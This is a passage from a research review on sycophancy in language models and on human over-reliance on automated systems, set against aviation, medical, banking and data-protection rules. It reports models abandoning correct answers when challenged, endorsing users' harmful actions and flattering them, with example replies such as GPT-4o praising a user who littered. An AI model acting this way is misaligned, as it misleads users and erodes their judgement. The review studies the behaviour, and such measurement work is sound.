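Unstable answers are a serious problem for the second approach. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), Laban and colleagues found that asking "are you sure?" reversed a model's answer in 46% of classifications, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. If a model would often give a different answer on a second attempt anyway, part of that 46% has nothing to do with pleasing the user. A researcher could estimate how much by asking the question again without expressing doubt, just as a judge-advisor experiment needs a group that answers twice without advice. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* also cites evidence that measured sycophancy changes substantially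 when the user phrases something as a question instead of asserting it.

### When a model should change its answer

Tests in which the user objects to the model's answer reverse the roles in the judge-advisor design. The model answers first, the user gives it "advice", and the model answers again. SycEval, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues used to measure abandoned answers, calls a change from right to wrong regressive sycophancy and a change from wrong to right progressive sycophancy. The regressive rate resembles the share of right answers that a person gives up after bad advice, which is the complement of relative self-reliance.

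The regressive rate means little without the progressive rate, as with a person's two reliance scores. A model that never changes its answer has a regressive rate of zero, but it also never corrects its wrong answers.

Even a change from right to wrong can be reasonable. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. Its users know something about the subject, so they object to 24 of its 30 wrong answers and only 14 of its 70 right ones. If the model has no other way to check, it should change its answer whenever a user objects, because 24 of the 38 objections are justified. Its score would rise from 70 to 80. A benchmark is closer to a case where a researcher objects to all 100 answers. Those objections contain no information about which answers are wrong, and the same policy would leave the model with only 30 right.

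A test that counts abandoned correct answers grades the model by outcome, as outcome-graded measures of reliance do with people, so it penalises some changes that were sensible given what the model could know. This criticism applies less to the arithmetic problems in SycEval, which a model can check for itself, and to a bare "are you sure?", which gives no reason to change. It applies more to the later rounds of SycEval, in which the user adds an argument or a citation. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, Atwell and colleagues used probability theory to compare models with a rational reasoner and concluded that rational updating does not fully explain sycophancy. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training against sycophancy can go so far that a model stops responding to good reasons.

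### Social sycophancy and the action endorsement rate

Many people ask chatbots about arguments with their family or partner, where there is no reference answer to check the reply against. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines social sycophancy as a model excessively affirming the user, including their actions, perspective and self-image. This can occur even when the model disagrees with what the user wrote. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies that they did what was right for them, the reply affirms the user's actions by contradicting their statement.

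They measure it with the action endorsement rate:

action endorsement rate = approving responses / (approving responses + disapproving responses)

Another language model classifies the responses, and the rate excludes those that neither explicitly approve nor disapprove of what the user did. Cheng and colleagues calculated this rate for 11 models on three datasets. The first contained 3,027 requests for personal advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. In these posts, readers had blamed the poster. The third contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

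The models' average endorsement rate on the advice questions was 48 percentage points higher than human advisers'. They sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit conflicts and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions. In one case, a poster had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. Readers blamed the poster because visitors to such a park are expected to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

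Cheng and colleagues summarise their results as models affirming users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This figure appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, although the 47% for harmful actions has no human figure to compare it with. On the advice questions, the models averaged 87% and the humans 39%, so the models' rate was more than twice as high, rather than one and a half times as high, as "49% more often" could be taken to mean.

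The formula also leaves out most of what the models wrote. A preprint of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives the counts behind the advice results, from which one can work out each type of response as a share of the total:

| Adviser | Approves | Disapproves | Neither | Endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 12% | 19% | 68% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 4% | 57% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 2% | 79% | 91% |
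| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18% | 5% | 77% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 3% | 85% | 83% |
| Average of the 11 models | 25% | 3% | 72% | 87% |

Qwen2.5-7B explicitly approved of what users did about as often as the human advisers did, but its endorsement rate is more than double theirs because it hardly ever disapproved. On average, the models approved about twice as often as the humans and disapproved about a sixth as often. A developer who removed the praise but not the reluctance to criticise would therefore fix only part of the problem. GPT-5 and GPT-4o have the same endorsement rate, though GPT-5 explicitly approved twice as often.

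Leaving out the middle group makes the measure more reliable. Two trained annotators agreed on only 49% of responses when they had to separate explicit approval, implied approval, disapproval and neutrality, compared with 84% when they only had to separate explicit approval from disapproval. But leaving the group out also removes implied approval, which may be the hardest kind for users to notice.

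Cheng and colleagues tested the models between March and August 2025, so the figures do not describe newer ones.

### What changes with the human baseline

The human advice in the first dataset came from top-voted Reddit comments and professional columnists. Readers may vote for comments because they are blunt or funny, and a columnist writes partly to entertain people other than the one who asked. A friend or a counsellor would probably be gentler, which would make the gap between models and humans smaller. The gap might be larger if researchers compared the models with mediators whose job is to make people see the other side.

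The baseline for the Reddit conflicts is zero because the researchers included only posts in which readers had blamed the poster. Any adviser who sometimes disagreed with those readers would score above zero, and so would a second group of Reddit readers. The models had to choose between two verdicts, so one that answered at random would side with the poster half the time. The average of 51% could therefore reflect a strong bias towards the user, poor moral judgement, or both. Results for posts in which readers had sided with the poster would help to separate these explanations. For example, a model that cleared 95% of those posters and 51% of the others would be lenient but able to tell the cases apart.

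Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit reflects the norms of a particular population and report that their findings hold when online crowdworkers provide the judgements instead. This reduces the concern about Reddit, but crowdworkers are also outsiders to the conflicts they judge.

ELEPHANT, a benchmark by some of the same researchers, includes a test that depends less on who is right. It takes a conflict in which readers sided with the poster and retells it from the other person's point of view. Yang and colleagues explain that a model counts as sycophantic if it tells each person that they were not in the wrong. Such a model sides with whoever is telling the story. The test is not perfect, because in some conflicts neither person has done anything wrong, but it comes close to the comparison that the opinion test needs, in which people on opposite sides ask the same question.

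### Asking people what they perceive

Batzner and colleagues found that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceive a model's responses as sycophantic. They consider this a serious gap because "sycophancy" describes a way of behaving towards a person. They recommend that researchers who do not measure perceptions use a more neutral term, such as "agreeableness bias".

Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, built a questionnaire that addresses part of this criticism. They drew 30 statements from dictionary definitions and earlier research, covering nine possible aspects of sycophancy. In the first study, 291 people each read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot on all 30. Rehani and colleagues then cut and revised the list, tested it on another 291 people, and confirmed the result with 295 more.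 Eight statements remained, in three groups that people tended to rate alike:

| Group | Statements about the chatbot (B) and the user (A) |
|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | Supported A's viewpoint; disagreed with A's points (reversed); questioned A's assumptions (reversed) |
| Obsequiousness | Showed excessive flattery; appeared eager to please A; prioritised getting in A's good graces |
| Excitement | Was enthusiastic about the conversation; appeared excited to engage with A |

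Researchers tested the scale on chatbots instructed either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. On a scale from 1 to 5, people gave the flattering chatbots an average of 4.09 and the challenging ones 2.70 in the second study, and 3.94 and 2.92 in the third. These chatbots were two extremes, and the scale has not yet been shown to distinguish between ordinary chatbots that differ only a little.

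The group scores are more informative than the total score. People who rated a chatbot as more obsequious trusted it less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 in the two studies), while those who rated it as more excited trusted it more (0.24 and 0.25). The total score was almost unrelated to trust because these two tendencies largely cancelled out. The usual trust questionnaire has a similar weakness when researchers combine trust and distrust in one score.

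Rehani and colleagues then had three language models apply the scale to 838 conversations. All three distinguished the flattering chatbots from the challenging ones, and the paper concludes that automated raters can do what human raters do, but the averages suggest a more cautious conclusion. People's excitement ratings for the two kinds of chatbot differed by only about 0.4 points, while the language models' ratings differed by 1.9 to 2.2 points. People rated only some of the conversations, but a gap this large suggests that the models partly scored each statement to fit their overall impression.

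The scale records perceptions, as Batzner and colleagues asked for, but it doesn't show whether the agreement was unwarranted. A chatbot that cheerfully confirms a correct answer would get a high score for uncritical agreement. In addition, the raters were reading other people's conversations, and flattery may be harder to notice when it is directed at you. In experiments described in a preprint by Cheng and colleagues, 7% of participants who talked to a sycophantic chatbot spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who talked to a critical one.

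### Motive, personalisation and politeness

In ancient Athens, a sycophant was someone who made false accusations for personal gain. Modern dictionaries define sycophancy as insincere praise meant to gain an advantage. Batzner and colleagues point out that this definition assumes a human with a motive. One research team apparently had similar doubts, and replaced "sycophancy" with "agreeableness bias" between two versions of the same paper in 2024.

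None of the tests in this section requires the model to have a motive. They record what it does when a user states an opinion, objects or describes a conflict, and training could produce a preference for agreement without any motive. The questionnaire is a partial exception because "eager to please" describes a motive, but respondents judge only how the chatbot appeared. Rehani and colleagues originally included statements about sincerity, but removed them because answers to them did not fit consistently with the rest. The scale therefore omits insincerity, which is central to the dictionary definitions. The word "sycophancy" can still mislead people into looking for an intention to deceive when the cause may be a set of training examples.

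Separating sycophancy from personalisation is harder. A chatbot should suggest different recipes to a vegetarian and a meat-eater, and explain a diagnosis differently to a doctor and a patient. A persona prompt contains both a background and an opinion, so a change in the answer could be a response to either. Researchers could keep the background the same and reverse only the opinion. If the model's answer about whether a tax cut created jobs then changes with the user's political opinion, the change is sycophantic, because that opinion has no bearing on what the tax cut did. For questions of taste, there may be no fact that limits how far the model should adapt.

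Politeness concerns how a chatbot says something, so a chatbot can be polite without being sycophantic, for example by kindly telling a user that they were wrong. Cheng and colleagues separated the two in their experiments on how sycophancy affects people, varying the warmth of a response independently of whether it approved of the user. ELEPHANT separates them less clearly, because it counts emotional validation and indirect advice as signs of sycophancy, although both can be appropriate towards someone recently bereaved. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as a failure of the boundary between social alignment and epistemic integrity, or roughly between getting on with the user and respecting the truth.

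Warmth and sycophancy may be hard to train separately. People who rated a chatbot as more sycophantic on the new scale also tended to rate it as more empathetic. Rehani and colleagues cite an experiment in which training language models to be warmer made them substantially more sycophantic, especially towards users who expressed vulnerability.

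## How do rules for aviation, medicine, banking and automated decisions describe the problem?

Regulators and accident investigators have written far more about the people who use automated systems, and the organisations that employ them, than about model behaviour such as sycophancy. They have borrowed several terms from human factors research, but much of their wording differs by field. Aviation and medical authorities describe a person's error, banking supervisors describe an institution's duty, and data protection law distinguishes decisions made by a person from those made by a machine. These descriptions are a poor guide to who must address the problem. For example, an authority can describe an error by a doctor but make a software company solely responsible for preventing it.

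### The crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 of the South Korean airline Asiana struck a seawall in front of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* is the accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States but does not regulate airlines.

The aircraft was too high on its approach. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that instead started a climb, because the aircraft was below the altitude set in the system. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle, which can adjust engine power to maintain speed, into HOLD mode, in which it does not control speed. Neither he, the instructor monitoring him nor a third pilot observing the approach noticed the change.

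At 500 feet, the aircraft had just slowed to the correct 137 knots, but its engines were still idling and it was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of the roughly 700 needed to stay on the proper path. Asiana's procedures required the approach to be stable by this point, so the crew should have climbed away and tried again. Instead, they continued the approach. At about 200 feet they realized they were too slow and too low, but they did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft was no longer able to.

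The NTSB attributes the crew's poor monitoring of airspeed to "expectancy, increased workload, fatigue, and automation reliance". Its formal statement of probable cause lists the poor monitoring alongside the mismanaged descent, the unintended deactivation of automatic speed control and the late decision to climb away, but does not mention reliance. According to FlightGlobal, Christopher Hart of the NTSB gave a simpler account at the public hearing, saying that the crew "over-relied" on automated systems that they did not fully understand.

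The full accident report explains the poor monitoring much as the complacency experiments of the 1990s did. In a passage quoted by the trade publisher Informa Markets, the NTSB wrote that operators often become complacent about highly reliable systems when they trust them highly and when manual tasks compete for their attention. The captain was busy returning to the proper descent path and expected the autothrottle to control the speed. The NTSB concluded that he did not monitor airspeed for at least 24 seconds and that the instructor did not monitor it for at least 17.

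Flight recorders do not record where pilots look, so investigators had to infer these figures from other evidence. But it is easier here than in most accidents to show how often the operator should have checked, as Moray and Inagaki require of investigators, because an aircraft descending at 1,200 feet per minute loses 480 feet in 24 seconds. Few people would defend ignoring the speed for that long so close to the ground.

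"Over-reliance" is still an awkward description of what went wrong. The captain counted on an autothrottle function that he had unintentionally switched off, rather than following bad advice or a wrong choice of speed from the autothrottle. Part of the explanation therefore has to be why he thought the function was on. The NTSB found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described the autothrottle and autopilot inadequately, which made pilots more likely to mistake one mode for another.

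According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, Asiana agreed that the complexity of these systems was a factor. Boeing denied that the systems had contributed and pointed to the 777's safety record. Pilots are most likely to stop checking a system that almost always works, so a good safety record does not rule out that the systems contributed. The crew still bear some responsibility despite the poor documentation, because they had an airspeed display in front of them throughout.

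The NTSB made 27 recommendations, all to organisations. Its *Safety Recommendation* (2014) to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, contains 15 of them, seven of which concern cockpit automation. For example, the NTSB asked the FAA to make Boeing improve its training on autothrottle modes, to review how the 777 controls airspeed, and to have experts develop requirements for low-energy alerts, which warn a crew that the aircraft is getting too slow or too low. In another *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked Asiana to let its pilots fly by hand more often, in training and on ordinary flights.

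The FAA had given airlines similar advice in a safety alert in January 2013, six months before the crash. It encouraged them to promote manual flying because continuous use of automatic systems could erode pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly. A working group that reported to the FAA on flight path management systems also looked beyond the individual pilot and made recommendations on equipment design, training and airspace operations.

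### European proposals for AI in aviation

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, sorts AI applications into three levels. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems cooperate with one, and Level 3 covers advanced automation in which the human user may be somewhere else or absent. The Asiana captain's mistake of neglecting the airspeed could happen with a Level 1 or Level 2 system. It can't happen when there is no user, so the evidence then has to be about whether the system itself is trustworthy.

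EASA's first proposal for rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, covers only Levels 1 and 2. According to Unmanned Airspace, the proposal contains guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA opened it for three months of consultation in November 2025. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, and neither proposal is binding until the EU adopts it.

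EASA also uses "reliance" in a different way from accident investigators. In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, EASA argues that the effort spent on assurance should match the safety risk and the "degree of reliance placed on the AI-based system". This kind of reliance is a choice an organisation makes in advance. Suppose an airport lets an AI system look for debris on the runway and stops sending people to check. Under EASA's approach, the airport's heavy reliance on the system calls for more evidence about the system but is not in itself a mistake.

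EASA slides on the website of ICAO, the United Nations civil aviation agency, also list human attachment and the risk of de-skilling among the ethical issues to assess. Attachment and de-skilling can develop over months or years, so an inquiry into a single flight could easily miss them.

### Can a doctor check the basis of a recommendation?

Under US law, whether medical software counts as a medical device can depend on how its makers intend doctors to rely on it. In 2016, Congress excluded some software from the legal definition of a device, so that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it as one. To qualify, software that supports clinical decisions has to meet four criteria:

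1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. Its purpose includes letting that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The FDA issued this version on 6 January 2026, replacing one from 2022, and reissued it on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but the criteria are law. Software that fails any of them remains a device, and the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective, but failing does not make the software illegal.

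A system that reads chest scans fails the first criterion no matter how radiologists use it. Independent review matters for other software, such as a program that proposes a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings.

In the guidance, the FDA defines automation bias as "the propensity of humans to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system". Like human factors researchers, it counts errors of commission and omission as automation bias. It adds that the bias increases when a decision is urgent, because the user has too little time to consider other information. The FDA cites only one source for this account, a 2004 conference paper by Cummings.

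For this reason, the FDA does not accept that a doctor can independently review recommendations for critical, time-sensitive decisions. For example, it does not intend to regulate a program that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, unless the program predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated urgency and a high level of automation as signs that software was replacing a doctor's judgement instead of supporting it, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software*. In a public briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA officials said that urgency now counts only in deciding whether a doctor can review the basis of a recommendation. They added that a prediction about the next 24 hours does not automatically fail.

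The FDA considers the urgency of the decision but not the doctor's workload. In its examples, it expects the doctor to have enough time and training to examine the basis of the software's advice. But a radiologist with forty reports to finish may have only a minute for each, even if no patient needs urgent treatment. Conditions at a hospital can therefore make the FDA's expectation wrong without any change to the software.

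Developers are supposed to make review possible mainly by providing information. The FDA recommends that they identify the intended users and patients, list the data the software needs, and describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm. The software should also show relevant patient details, including missing or unexpected data.

One FDA example is a program that suggests follow-up options for people with chronic lung disease, based partly on their daily step counts. The program compares the patient's average with that of similar patients and points out days with missing counts. A doctor might then realise that a worrying average came from a week when the patient kept forgetting the step counter.

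Such information is evidence of what a doctor could check, but not of whether doctors check it. The FDA writes that some developers may need usability testing, but officials said at the briefing that they had no specific recommendations on what testing would be enough. Developers do not have to report how often doctors accept wrong advice or abandon their own correct findings. The phrase "rely primarily" also has no threshold, so it is unclear whether it covers a doctor who gives equal weight to her own estimate and the software's, which is a weight of advice of 0.5.

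Explaining recommendations also does little about errors of omission, although the FDA includes them in its definition. If software fails to suggest a test that the patient needs, the doctor has no recommendation to review. A note about missing data might alert her, but only if missing data caused the problem. In Skitka's second experiment, training also did little about errors of omission.

The 2026 version is more permissive about software that gives one recommendation, such as a specific antibiotic, instead of several options. The FDA still considers that such software fails the third criterion, but it does not intend to enforce the rules for devices if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Independent review becomes more important with a single recommendation because the doctor only has to approve it, rather than choose from a list.

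Officials also said that software using a large language model may qualify if it does enough to enable independent review. Giving reasons should not be sufficient, because a doctor may be unable to check a fluent explanation that has no source. If the software identifies a clinical guideline, she can compare the recommendation with it. Software that advises patients directly cannot qualify, because the third criterion covers only recommendations to health professionals.

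### Effective challenge in banking

US banking supervisors have focused on how a bank tests its models. From 2011, their main text was SR 11-7, a supervisory letter from the Federal Reserve. It described effective challenge as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. Under the letter, effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. For example, an analyst who reviews a lending model needs a reason to look for faults, the skill to find them, and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed.

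On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the regulators also withdrew several related documents, including 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

The new guidance retains effective challenge, described as critical analysis by "objective experts" throughout a model's life. They need expertise, enough independence to remain objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change. The description no longer includes incentives, although the regulators mention elsewhere that a model's developers and validators may have conflicting incentives.

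The evidence is about how well the model performs. Validators examine its design and assumptions, compare its outputs with what later happened, and monitor whether it continues to work as conditions change. If a model predicted that 2% of a group of borrowers would default and 5% did, the bank would have to consider adjusting or rebuilding it. The regulators also recommend that banks document their models adequately and keep enough information about all of them to understand their risks.

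A bank can do all of this well and still have staff who rely on a model uncritically. Suppose its experts test a credit scoring model thoroughly and approve it, and a loan officer then accepts every score without reading the application. Effective challenge took place before she saw the score and did not involve her. The regulators recognise that people can misuse a sound model, and they encourage users to understand its limits and to supplement its output with other information. But they do not describe how a bank would find out whether its loan officers do so.

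SR 11-7 described the people who use models better than SR 26-2 does. It warned that their challenges tend to be one-sided, because they are less likely to question a result that benefits them. For example, a trader whose bonus depends on a portfolio's value has little reason to ask whether the model has overvalued it. SR 26-2 says managers may raise questions "particularly when the outcomes are unexpected", but it omits the warning about results that benefit the user. Sycophancy poses a similar risk because people may be slow to question an answer they wanted to hear.

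The new guidance does not make effective challenge a duty. The regulators write that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of the law or to unsafe or unsound practices. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

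A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to use their existing risk management to decide what controls such systems need. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that this leaves bankers to sort out many concerns alone. The regulators plan to request information on generative and agentic AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

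For now, the guidance covers a traditional statistical model that scores a loan application, but not a chatbot that a loan officer asks to check her reasons for approving the loan. Unlike the scoring model, the chatbot might agree with her because she has told it what she thinks.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act names automation bias in Article 14, which applies to high-risk AI systems, including most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Providers must also help these people stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. ICAO quotes this clause in its material on AI.

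The legal duties fall on organisations, although the tendency is found in individuals. The provider must build in suitable means of oversight or identify measures for the user organisation to take. Article 26 requires that organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Documentation and instructions for use must cover the oversight measures. Article 14 does not set a maximum rate at which people may follow wrong outputs, or prescribe a way to measure that rate.

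Knowing that an automated aid can make mistakes does little to protect people from automation bias. Skitka's students knew this about their aid and still followed most of its false directives. A bank might satisfy much of Article 14 with a training session and an override button, even if its loan officers rarely used the button.

Article 14 requires more than awareness for systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This makes it less likely that one person's carelessness will decide the outcome. But both people know the system has reported a match, so they could still make the same mistake for the same reason.

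These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law, which took effect in July 2026, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Aviation will have its own version of the duties, and EASA's work on AI rules includes a framework that responds to the part of the Act containing Article 14.

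### Who made the decision?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no term for over-reliance. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if, for example, the person has explicitly consented or a contract requires it. In those cases, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

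Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by merely having an employee sign every decision. Human involvement has to be more than a token gesture and has to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. If an employee routinely applies a computer's result without any real influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

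In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 of the GDPR to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores to predict whether people will repay their debts. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for information about the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in general terms how it calculated scores, but would not disclose the details. It argued that its customers, such as the bank, made the actual decisions.

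The Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection. SCHUFA, which calculated the score, could explain it but claimed not to have made any decision, and the bank might be unable to explain a score it had not calculated.

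"Draws strongly" describes reliance, and evidence of agreement is not enough to prove it. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores. If its staff would have refused 95 of them based on income and existing debts alone, the score made little difference. If they would have refused only 40, the score determined most of the other decisions. The refusal rate is 97% in both cases, so a court would need evidence of what the staff would have done without the score to tell them apart. Researchers face the same difficulty when they measure reliance.

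The UK has since replaced Article 22 in its own law with provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which took effect in February 2026. Under these provisions, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, which means automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The provisions set no threshold for "meaningful", but the government can specify in regulations which kinds of involvement count.

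The UK's new provisions also allow more automated decisions than the GDPR does. The main remaining restrictions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. For other significant decisions, an organisation must provide safeguards, including information about the decision and ways to contest it and obtain human intervention.

The EU and UK rules both treat human involvement in a decision as either meaningful or not, although it varies by degree. If an employee's involvement counts as meaningful, the special protections for automated decisions no longer apply, even if she gave the score most of the weight. Someone she wrongly refuses then has fewer rights under these provisions than someone refused by a machine alone, although other laws may still apply.

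### The person who errs and the organisation that has to act

| Text | What it names | Who is expected to prevent it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB on Asiana 214 | Automation reliance and inadequate monitoring | The FAA, Boeing and Asiana | Reconstruction of the accident |
| EASA's AI proposals | Degree of reliance on the system | Organisations that develop or use it | Assurance in proportion to risk and reliance |
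| FDA guidance (2026) | Automation bias | The software developer | Information that lets a doctor review the advice, and sometimes usability tests |
| SR 26-2 (2026) | Model risk, which effective challenge should reduce | The bank | Validation, monitoring and documentation |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Automation bias | The provider and the organisation using the system | Documented oversight measures and competent overseers |
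| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision based solely on automated processing | The organisation that decides, or one whose score it draws on strongly | Whether a person had real influence on the result |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | No meaningful human involvement | The organisation responsible for the decision | What the person contributed and how far profiling produced the decision |

As the usual division suggests, aviation and medical authorities describe a person's error, but they mostly ask others to prevent it. The NTSB's statement of probable cause is about the crew, but its recommendations went to a regulator, a manufacturer, an airline and other organisations. The FDA defines automation bias as a human propensity, yet its guidance is for developers and places no duty on doctors or hospitals. The AI Act fits the division worst, because it combines a psychological term with duties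 for the provider and the organisation using the system.

Banking fits better, since the guidance is almost entirely about what a bank should do. But supervisors have explicitly made it unenforceable, and the older letter also described how self-interest weakens people's challenges to a model. Data protection law does deal with who made a decision, but to determine that, a court or regulator has to examine a person's behaviour, specifically how much they relied on the system.

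These texts raise different questions about the same behaviour. A loan officer at a bank with branches in the United States and the EU might spend 30 seconds on each application and follow a credit score in 97 cases out of 100. US supervisors would want to know whether independent experts had tested the score. If the score had been tested and predicted defaults well, the supervisors might not be concerned about her speed. Under the GDPR, the question would be whether she had any real influence on the decisions, which the quality of the score would not show. From December 2027, the AI Act will add the question of whether the provider and the bank enabled her to recognise and reject a wrong score.

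If the score predicts defaults much better than she does and she cannot tell when it is wrong, her best strategy may well be to follow it. The bank might still encourage her to overrule it more often to show that her involvement was meaningful, which would make its lending decisions less accurate.

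## Does the cause lie in the model, the person or the organisation?

Agreement data cannot show whether the cause lies in the model, the person or the organisation, because different causes can produce the same rate of agreement. In the example of the 100 scans, the radiologist and the system agreed on 66 from the start. She then adopted its answer on 17 of the other 34, which brought their agreement to 83%. Suppose instead that she never changes her mind and the system is a chatbot that receives her findings before giving its own. If it copies her finding on 17 of those 34 scans, whether or not its own answer would have been right, they again agree on 83%.

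| | She adopts 17 of its answers | It copies 17 of hers |
|---|---|---|
| Scans on which they finally agree | 83 | 83 |
| Her correct answers | 75 | 70 |
| Its correct answers | 80 | 75 |

In the first case, the radiologist gains five correct answers from the system. In the second, she gains nothing, and the chatbot loses five correct answers by copying her. A hospital that kept only the final answers would see 83% both times. To tell the cases apart, it would also need the answer each gave before seeing the other's.

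Even with that record, a researcher could not tell whether the cause lies in the person or the organisation. The radiologist might have adopted the 17 answers because she lacks confidence, or because the hospital makes her write a justification whenever she departs from the system's reading. Her first answers, the advice and her final answers could be identical in both cases. To find out whether the rule matters, a researcher has to randomly assign radiologists to work with or without it, and give both groups the same scans and advice.

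### A chatbot that takes the user's side

The best case for blaming the model comes from experiments on sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues measured how often models endorse users' actions, and also ran three experiments with 2,405 people to find out how this endorsement affects users. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts in which Reddit readers had blamed the poster, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of their actions. The first experiment also varied whether the reply's tone was warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants talked to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives, and the chatbot either took their side or did not.

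The table gives the estimated effect of approval, compared with disapproval, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, supposed writer varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 (62%) | +1.55 (43%) | +1.03 (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 (−28%) | −1.04 (−21%) | −0.49 (−10%) |
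| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The points are more informative than the percentages, which depend on where the scale starts. The 25% in the last column would be about 33% if the same answers were scored from 0 to 6. By either measure, the effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm views about them.

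Neither the tone of the reply nor whether participants believed an AI wrote it measurably changed how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Participants did trust an adviser less when they believed it was an AI, so labelling advice as AI-written may reduce trust in the advice without reducing its influence.

Feeling in the right is a belief, trust is an attitude, and willingness to make amends is an intention, so none of these is reliance. The wish to ask the adviser again is also an intention, and it might or might not develop into dependence. Participants' letters to the other person in the conflict come closest to reliance. Among participants who had received disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. The advice partly determined what people wrote, though apologising in an experiment is easier than apologising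 in person.

It is harder to say whether this was over-reliance. Reddit readers' verdicts served as a standard for the imagined conflicts, but in the live chats only one of the people in each conflict described it, and some of these participants may not have owed anyone an apology.

The experiments also had no neutral reply, so they can't show how much each chatbot contributed to the difference in ratings. If participants in the live chat would have rated themselves 4.6 for being in the right without talking to anyone, the approving chatbot might have raised that to 5.1 and the disapproving one lowered it to 4.1. With a different starting point, one chatbot might have caused the whole difference. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the gap and explain that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval.

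### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

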